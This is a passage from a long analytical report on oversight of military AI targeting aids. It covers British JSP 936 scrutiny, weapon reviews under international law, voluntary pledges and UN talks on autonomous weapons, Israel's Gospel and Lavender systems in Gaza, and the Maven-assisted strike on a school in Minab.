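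In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024), the government largely agreed with the Lords about training. It cited an earlier commitment to explore a special trade for military AI operators and to license and recertify them where appropriate. The version of JSP 936 published nine months later required training and supervision but not a licence.

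The government conceded less on other points. It declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, partly because it feared that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a ban. It said it could not easily separate spending on AI from the cost of the larger programmes that contain it. It promised to share "suitable information" with Parliament where secrecy was necessary, which in practice gives the ministry much of the control over what Parliament sees.

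The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) did not test compliance with JSP 936 either. The committee left ethics to the Lords, whose inquiry had finished before the ministry published the rules. The committee found "very limited information" about which AI skills the ministry thought it needed. About forty senior leaders had taken a digital course, which at the time of the evidence included only one session on AI. The committee asked for a skills survey and more teaching about AI in military education.

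Its main complaint, though, was that the ministry talked about AI more than it used it. MPs were pressing the ministry to adopt AI faster, so their scrutiny checked under-use at least as much as over-reliance. Emma Lewell-Buck, who presented the report, said that "we still do not have a clear picture" of the ministry's work on AI, in an exchange that the MP Julian Lewis reproduces on his website. The government replied in April, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The ministry later referred readers to that response for details of its central guidance and training.

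The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, looked at AI across government in March 2025. According to TechMarketView's *Government AI response* (2025), the committee found a persistent shortage of skills and very slow progress on transparency, and the science department, DSIT, accepted the criticisms and promised action. DSIT later admitted in a letter to Parliament that it still had no clear forecasts of demand for AI skills. These findings make the defence organisations' complaints about skills more believable, but they don't show whether a drone operator knows the limits of a particular AI aid.

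In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of how to put JSP 936 into practice. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They considered the rules a foundation that still needed better methods, guidance and organisational skills. They interpreted the text of the rules and did not audit the systems the rules cover.

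The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub, has added a handbook on how to develop and document AI in line with JSP 936, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The ministry also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. It is unclear whether that review has happened. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells written after March 2026, still treated JSP 936 as the main British framework.

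The National Audit Office, which audits government departments on Parliament's behalf, is well placed to compare the yearly statements with the evidence behind them. It is independent of the ministry and has legal rights to see its documents. It is unclear whether the office has ever audited compliance with JSP 936. An audit could start with a sample of systems that the ministry rated moderate or minor, because senior officials are least likely to have seen those. For each system, the auditors could ask for the list of known weaknesses, then ask a few operators what was on it.

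## International law and pledges on trained users and weapon reviews

Britain's Ministry of Defence can rewrite JSP 936 whenever it chooses, but not the treaties that Britain has joined. The most important one for military AI is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians in wars between states. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain, China and Russia, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not.

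Article 36 of the Protocol requires weapon reviews. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to spare civilians.

The main precautions are also customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the Protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires weapon reviews, but the United States carries them out under its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires one before such a weapon is fielded.

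### Precautions in attack

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile has to do less than an analyst looking at a vehicle parked beside a warehouse. The analyst could often ask for another drone pass or compare the picture with last week's.

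If the analyst has only one minute because a commander wants the queue cleared quickly, it is hard to argue that a longer look was not feasible. A commander who sets that pace is helping to plan the attacks, and so shares the duty with the analyst.

People who misunderstand the software can also misjudge how much checking the law requires. An analyst who thinks 95% of the marks are right may believe a glance is enough, but a glance is plainly inadequate where targets are so rare that only 16% of the marks are right. Planners are legally judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard protects people who make honest mistakes, but it does little to protect a commander who avoided asking for the error rate.

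### What a weapon reviewer has to ask

Article 36 leaves the method of review to each state. Suppose government lawyers are reviewing the software that marks rocket launchers, together with the artillery that fires at approved marks. They need a precise account of the intended use, including the terrain, the kinds of target and how long an analyst will have for each mark. Because the article covers "some or all circumstances", they can approve the software for open desert and rule it out for towns, but someone then has to tell the units about that limit.

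The lawyers also need the error rates for those conditions. Where launchers are rare, most marks are wrong, and no reviewer could reasonably approve artillery that fired at every mark. The system's lawfulness therefore depends heavily on how many false marks the analysts reject, so the lawyers need that figure too.

Foreseeable misuse is harder to deal with in law. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a state must consider a weapon's normal expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A review can therefore sensibly leave out the case of a commander who deliberately shells a market. But radiologists and other doctors have accepted wrong advice from AI in repeated experiments, so a hurried analyst approving a wrong mark is part of normal use. The reviewer should expect this error and ask what the interface, the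 training and the second look do to prevent it.

A weapon may need a new legal review after it is updated. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, says states should review any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It says they should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during use, without human intervention. Without these safeguards, an army could end up using a system that differs from the one its lawyers approved.

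Suppose an update raises the share of military objects that the software marks from 95% to 98%, but also raises the share of civilian objects it wrongly marks from 5% to 8%. The supplier can truthfully advertise that the new version misses fewer targets, but among 1,000 objects of which 10 are military, it wrongly marks about 79 civilian objects instead of 50, and the share of its marks that are correct falls from 16% to 11%. This change seems significant enough for a new review.

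The army could detect the change by running the update on 1,000 new pictures of civilian objects. It would find about 80 false marks, compared with the 50 expected from the old version, and chance would seldom shift the count by more than 14. The lawyers could agree in advance how large a rise would require them to review the software again, so that nobody has to argue over what counts as "significant" close to a deadline.

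### Does software that only recommends targets need a review?

One can argue that international law does not require a legal review of software that informs commanders, because the software is neither a weapon nor a way of fighting. It gives information to a person who decides, as a map or binoculars would, and that person must still take precautions. Governments also have few weapons lawyers, who would have little time to review missiles if they had to review every such program.

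The argument for review starts from the phrase "means or method of warfare", which covers more than weapons. An army that lets software propose its targets has changed how it fights, even if it fires the same shells. Precautions at the time of the attack also can't reveal some faults. An analyst can recheck the picture but has no time to measure the software's error rate, so someone has to measure it beforehand.

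The international relations scholar Bode (2025) adds in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that focusing on the person at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. A weapon review could examine those stages.

Bode notes that decision-support systems can organise data, predict events or advise on a course of action. As with the US directive, it is better to decide which systems to review by whether their output singles out a particular target than by whether they give advice. The launcher software, for example, only describes a vehicle, but in a unit that fires at launchers, that description is in effect a recommendation.

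In September 2026, the expert group may have created another route to weapon review, perhaps by accident. It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it.

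In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the new wording is looser. Sensors and analysis software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon simply because they can feed data to one, and Article 36 might then require a review of them. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, and Sari thinks it is unclear whether states intended the wider result. Even on the wider reading, the launcher software would count only if its marks could go to a weapon able to attack by itself, and not if a gun crew had to fire.

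### The Political Declaration and the summits

Voluntary pledges cover recommendation software more clearly. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration applies to military AI in general, including decision support, and more than 50 states have endorsed it.

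Under Provision G, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Including those who approve its use usefully extends the pledge to commanders. But the provision sets no standard for sufficient understanding. A state could claim compliance after an afternoon of lectures, although even a 20-hour course did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from automation bias.

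The declaration also probably deserves little credit for the training rules that its leading supporters now have. Britain adopted its principle of understanding in 2022, and the United States put operator training into its revised weapons directive a month before it launched the declaration, so both governments were mostly promising what they had already decided to do. Any influence the declaration has is more likely to show in states that had no such rules, but there is little public evidence from them.

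A related series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supported risk assessment, testing and training for operators, but took on no legal obligations. The fall in support suggests that countries had become less willing to make even modest promises.

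### The Global Commission's recommendations

The Dutch government launched a Global Commission (GC REAIM) at the first summit, chaired by the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun. Its 17 other commissioners included Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the cadet study, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) sets out three guiding principles and five core recommendations, followed by guidance for each stage of a system's life and for states and industry.

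The Commission's central recommendation is "responsibility by design", which means that developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout the system's life, and the armed forces should organise to support it. For the launcher software, this would mean deciding early what an analyst needs to see to reject a crane truck, instead of leaving the instructors to make up for a poor display. The Commission also wants informed human decisions, testing suited to the context, and red lines on the use of AI in nuclear decision-making.

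The Commission's advice covers many uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, including analysts' software, which the UN talks mostly do not cover. In their foreword, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers mention a mismatch between training data and the situation on the ground, a limit that a commander can overlook. But the commissioners wrote in their own names, and no state has to follow their advice.

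### What the UN talks decided in 2026

The UN's expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the group received a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft provisions without settling whether they would become law.

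Under the December 2025 draft, states should make sure that people understand what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do, by testing it realistically and training operators and the chain of command. They should also provide understandable interfaces and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft used "should" for legal reviews as well, even though parties to Additional Protocol I already have to carry them out. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the delegates that these measures ought to become the basis for legal rules.

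The text became softer in places before the group adopted it. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph on 3 September 2026 because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the corresponding provision in the December draft, states were not to make autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

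The chair also amended a paragraph, apparently the one on capabilities and limitations, saying that "an understanding is difficult to ensure". States would instead ensure that people *can* understand the system. This change is a loss because a state could comply by supplying a clear manual, whereas the earlier wording gave it a reason to find out whether operators had understood. Armenia welcomed the fact that the draft kept legal reviews and safeguards concerning bias, which suggests that the line on automation bias survived, though "bias" could also refer to skewed data.

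The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at nearly 130. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the text for not reflecting all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The convention's Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the text. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal from Peru's ambassador that would have started treaty negotiations, with fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But the Review Conference works by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block a proposal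 no matter how many countries support it.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "international instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

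### Who verifies, and what a breach costs

| Rule or pledge | Is it binding? | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, on parties to the Protocol | Disputed | The state itself |
| Article 57 | Yes, on parties, and largely on others through custom | Yes, when people use it to plan or decide on an attack | Usually the attacker's own investigators, occasionally a court |
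| Political Declaration | No | Yes | No outside body |
| 2026 summit declaration | No | Yes, as military AI | No outside body |
| UN expert group's 2026 report | No, except where it restates existing law | Only if the software counts as part of an autonomous weapon | No outside body |

Even the binding rules have weak enforcement. States do not have to publish their weapon reviews, and few have explained in detail how they carry them out. Outsiders usually can't tell whether lawyers rejected a system, restricted it or never saw it. The Protocol's international fact-finding commission can investigate only with the consent of the states involved.

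A state that breaks the Protocol may owe compensation, though victims seldom have a court where they can claim it from a foreign army. Criminal prosecution mostly requires proof that someone meant to attack civilians or knew what would happen, so analysts who trusted a wrong mark in good faith rarely face it. Skipping a weapon review carries no set penalty, and a government that breaks a voluntary pledge faces some embarrassment if the breach becomes known.

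### Voluntary norms or a treaty

At the Review Conference the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. One argument for pledges is that governments can agree on them quickly, extend them to decision support and revise them as the technology changes. Armed forces also have their own reasons to train people well, such as the risk of shooting down their own aircraft. Since 2023 Australia has convened three expert meetings at which governments compared how they review autonomous weapons. A government with no review procedure could learn a lot from these comparisons without a new treaty.

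However, self-interest did not lead the US Army to fix Patriot's training before 2003, and a new government can abandon a pledge without anyone else's consent. The United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024 but not the declaration in A Coruña less than two years later. Supporters of a treaty also argue that states did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

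The landmine ban is a partial precedent. When talks under the same weapons convention produced only restrictions on mines in 1996, the states that wanted a ban negotiated one elsewhere the following year. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. So a treaty can change what its members do even if the largest military powers stay out, but members may leave when they feel endangered. A ban on some autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than the mine ban, because a mine is easier to identify than a software setting that lets a drone fire without approval.

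A treaty based on the current text would do little for the analyst, because it would mainly cover weapons that attack without a person's intervention. The pledges cover the analyst's software, but they commit governments only to provide training, not to check whether it works. Governments could close part of that gap before 2028 by agreeing to plant errors in exercises and tell each other what share their operators caught. Some would refuse because the figures might help an enemy, but they could still give the figures to their own weapon reviewers, who need them to judge whether the system is lawful.

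## Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

In 2021, Israel first used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The military relied on them far more after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and Israel began bombing Gaza.

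Public knowledge of the two systems comes mainly from unnamed officers, the Israeli military and later press investigations. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, quotes six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom defended how the military used the system. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six accounts, which Abraham shared with the newspaper, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

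The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said. The IDF had not let outsiders examine the systems when Sylvia (2025) assessed them for the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean. The most detailed later investigation is *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald republished. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them unnamed. Some of these interviewees may also have spoken to Abraham.

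### What the systems do

Gospel searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of military activity. Dwoskin describes one algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. The algorithm did a week of work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

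According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. It learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for other people who share them. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often can raise a person's score.

Human Rights Watch (2024) infers from an Israeli officer's presentation that Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, developers train the software on examples of people they believe are militants and a much larger group whose status they don't know, so the training data includes no confirmed civilians. Someone has to investigate a sample of the people the software marked to find out how often it is wrong.

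The IDF disputes this description. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that it had no AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender was only a database. That statement is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine that found "dangerous people" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He may have meant a different tool, but three of Dwoskin's sources say that Lavender scores people.

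### The checks in each account

| Check | Officers in Abraham | IDF | Dwoskin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Staff checked several hundred names and found 90% accuracy | Staff verify the data; no error rate given | Audits found errors in language software |
| Score threshold | Officers lowered it when targets ran short | No scores mentioned | Lavender gives scores; no threshold described |
| Analyst's confirmation | For junior men, only that the target was male | Independent examination of every target, then an officer's approval | Three minutes to five hours, but sometimes no corroboration |
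| Legal advice | The legal department approved unusually high limits on civilian deaths | Part of the commander's decision | In the older procedure, a lawyer validated each target |
| Civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for one junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike | About 15 for one low-level member, citing soldiers' testimony |

In its fullest account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) mainly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say they did. Both accounts could be accurate, because a unit can ignore a rule that remains in force. The IDF could show that analysts did more than confirm the software's suggestions by publishing how many they rejected.

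According to Dwoskin, the military relaxed at least one rule at the start of the war, requiring analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction with one piece of intelligence from human sources instead of two. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

*Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that the IDF has described Gospel's goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and an analyst's. This would be a strong check only if the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing the machine's recommendation.

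The limits on civilian deaths also depended on how well the military could estimate who was in a building. Dwoskin reports that one unit used software that counted phones connected to a nearby tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. A building showed green if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and the unit could then pass it to a commander for a decision. Suppose 500 of a district's 1,000 residents are still there, but only 200 of them have a working phone. The software would calculate 20% and show green, although half the residents were still there. The soldier who described the method objected that it ignored dead batteries and children without phones.

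Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, raised a further objection to fixed limits. She told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in one strike and clearly not in another, so no single number could make a whole category of strikes lawful. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the military never meant its formula to lead to automatic approval. But an officer interviewed by Abraham said that in practice the limits applied to all junior militants, without anyone weighing each case.

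### The dispute over 20 seconds

The most widely repeated claim about Lavender, that a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target, comes from a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. The officer used that time to check whether the person had a male voice. The military wings have no women members, so a woman's voice suggested that the software had made a mistake. The 20 seconds covered only this identity check, not the whole decision to bomb, which also included a later examination of the expected civilian deaths.

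The check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who would pass the check.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, says in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and cites an article by Dwoskin that only partly supports this. The article reports that vetting took at least three minutes, which contradicts B. if the figure covers every target. But it also quotes someone who said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Most plausibly, some officers barely checked junior targets during part of the war. Nobody has published how many targets they handled this way.

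B. checked dozens of people a day, but 60 checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each of 37,000 names in about eight days, or five hours on each in 11 weeks, though their other work would have made this take longer. Still, the length of the check was partly a choice about priorities. One officer told Abraham that junior militants were not worth the time and manpower. The choice matters legally because commanders must take feasible precautions.

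### From 37,000 names to 3,700 errors

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war the military let them adopt Lavender's list without rechecking it, after the sample had shown 90% accuracy. At its peak the list contained about 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

That number is much less certain than it looks. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4% because of sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the checkers counted as an error. Abraham writes that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the 10% to be people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If the checkers counted these employees as correctly marked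 because they worked for Hamas, they understated how many civilians the software had marked.

The training data may have made this worse. One source said developers had included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The accounts also don't explain what the checkers compared the names with. If the checkers relied on the same intercepted messages as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes.

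The size of the list can't settle the question. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian. But Lavender also marked members of Islamic Jihad, and Israeli military intelligence later listed 47,653 people whom it considered active in the two groups' military wings.

Being on the list did not necessarily lead to a strike. The IDF denies that it was a list of people approved for attack, and there is no public count of how many people on it the air force bombed. Abraham's sources disagree about how long the strikes on junior militants lasted. In a later part of his report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, an officer called E. says that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If so, it ended at about the time others say the military approved automatic use of Lavender's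 list. Another source said that tens of thousands of names went into tracking software a few weeks later. This software, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered a family home.

The error rate also leaves out people who died beside a correctly identified militant. Suppose the air force bombs the homes of 1,000 marked men, 100 of them wrongly marked, and each strike kills five civilians besides the marked man. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians. Without the marking errors, the air force would bomb 900 homes and still kill 4,500 civilians. A more accurate system would have saved some lives, but the policy of bombing men at home and the limits on civilian deaths would have affected the death toll much more.

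### What happens when officers lower the threshold

B. told Abraham that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering it produces more names, and the additional names are more likely to be wrong. The following numbers are invented, and assume that 30,000 people in Gaza belong to the two military wings:

| Lowest score marked | Members marked | Others marked | All names | Share wrong |
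|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14,250 | 750 | 15,000 | 5% |
| 80 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 27,750 | 9,250 | 37,000 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 12,000 names, of which 6,750 (56%) are wrong. As with the rare rocket launchers, people who are not militants greatly outnumber those who are, so a lower threshold soon includes many non-militants. If staff had measured a 10% error rate at 80 and commanders still relied on that rate at 70, the commanders would expect 3,700 wrong names when there were 9,250.

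A threshold can be a useful check if someone controls it and measures the results. In this example, staff who investigated 100 of the added names would find about 56 errors, more than enough to warn a commander. No public account appears to describe anyone taking a new sample after officers moved Lavender's threshold. A high threshold also has a military drawback, since a threshold of 90 would leave more than half of the militants off the list. But Sylvia warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with a good system.

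### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The list of 47,653 names became public in 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* used the military's record of militants killed to estimate the civilian share of deaths. According to Common Dreams, the military confirmed that the database existed but called the published figures "incorrect" without explaining why. The estimate would be too high if the military failed to identify many of the fighters it killed. The estimate also covers deaths from all kinds of attack, so it can't show how often Lavender was wrong.

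In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In it they describe the killing of civilians as "calculated and intentional". Hardly anyone had seen the film when Israeli condemnation came, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA*. The military complained that it had not received a copy and so could not answer specific allegations.

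The Jerusalem Post reports that air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. Such a diversion would be a working check, but it would protect passers-by and not a man the software had wrongly marked as a militant. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) questions whether the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That objection is reasonable when an intelligence officer describes what commanders or lawyers were thinking, but it has less force against an officer like B., who described his own checks.

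Researchers have also argued that the system itself is the problem. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender breaches international humanitarian law. As of early December 2026, no government or international body appears to have published an audit of either system.

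The officers said that by April 2024 the military had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. E. gave a different reason, that commanders wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. People had also become harder to track because so many homes had been destroyed. None of these reasons was that an audit had found too many errors.

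### Over-trust or accepted risk

One explanation is that people trusted Lavender too much. B. said that officers checked its output more carefully at first, then stopped because it was right most of the time. He also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human Rights Watch lists automation bias among the dangers of such tools. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend training, a named person accountable for each engagement, and careful review of every target that AI generates. Their advice is about military decision support in general, and would help if the problem was simply that officers misjudged the software.

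The other explanation is that commanders knew the software made many mistakes and accepted them. The officers said the military measured the error rate before it approved wider use. One told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically", and another that in wartime you accept the margin of error and "live with it". The footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?* also attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted.

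There is also evidence of pressure from political leaders. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why there were not 5,000 and said, "I don't care about targets." After 35 days the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, very little can be learned from a human signature on each strike.

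If the officers' accounts are broadly accurate, the military's willingness to accept risk explains the strikes on junior militants better than officers' over-trust in the software does. B. already knew that the software was sometimes wrong, which is what a course on automation bias would have taught him. He could have spent longer on each name, but he couldn't restore the two-source rule or lower the number of civilians that the military was prepared to kill.

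Commanders may still have misunderstood how much risk they were accepting. If they approved a 10% error rate and officers then lowered the threshold, that rate no longer applied. Dwoskin also writes that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from AI and findings from human analysts. A commander who didn't know that a name came from Lavender had no reason to ask about the system's error rate.

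The military's records could help separate the two explanations, because they should show whether staff took a new sample after each change of threshold and whether the results reached the commanders who approved the strikes. If commanders never saw a new error rate, labelling AI-derived targets and repeating the sample would address much of the problem. If they saw it and approved strikes anyway, the military would need limits that those commanders could not relax, and an investigator outside their chain of command to examine the strikes.

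## The Maven system and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Staff had prepared that day's targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. The US military gave the investigation to a general from outside the command responsible for the strike, but the general's findings do not appear to have become public by early December.

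### What Maven does

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to train software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Google was the project's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and that Palantir took over.

The recognition software is now part of the Maven Smart System, which shows the software's marks on one screen with radar data, satellite images and intelligence reports. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes how the system has also suggested coordinates and ranked targets with the help of a commercial language model. Staff then vet the list, and commanders decide what to strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently. It is therefore decision support with a human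 in the loop, which the US directive on autonomous weapons may not cover.

Some targets come from live images and others mostly from stored records. If a drone films a rocket launcher, the software can mark it within moments. A naval base is more likely to come from a database entry, which may be many years old. Even software that is very good at recognising vehicles can't determine whether the navy still uses a particular building.

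Maven's main selling point is speed. Hudson writes that planning which once took weeks became a real-time operation. Bloomberg reported that the time spent on lists of proposed targets fell from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. In March, while the Minab investigation was still open, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

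A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff may have spent longer than that considering each one. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

The speed also doesn't show how well anyone checked the targets. If software cuts the work on a target from three hours to ten minutes, a commander can let the analyst use the saved time to check it, or ask for 18 targets in the same three hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

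### How the school stayed on the target list

The most detailed account is an investigation Bloomberg published in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline mentions only AI, but the officials blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI.

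The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. US databases listed the compound as military. But Bloomberg reported that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016.

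A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, quotes Reuters reporting that the school also had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business directory.

A US military analyst noticed the changes in 2019, almost seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The analyst had no effective way to correct the entry that others would use.

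In the last days of February, US forces received an order for an extensive assault. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that Airwars quotes. Maven then included the site among its recommendations for the first day, Bloomberg's sources said. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

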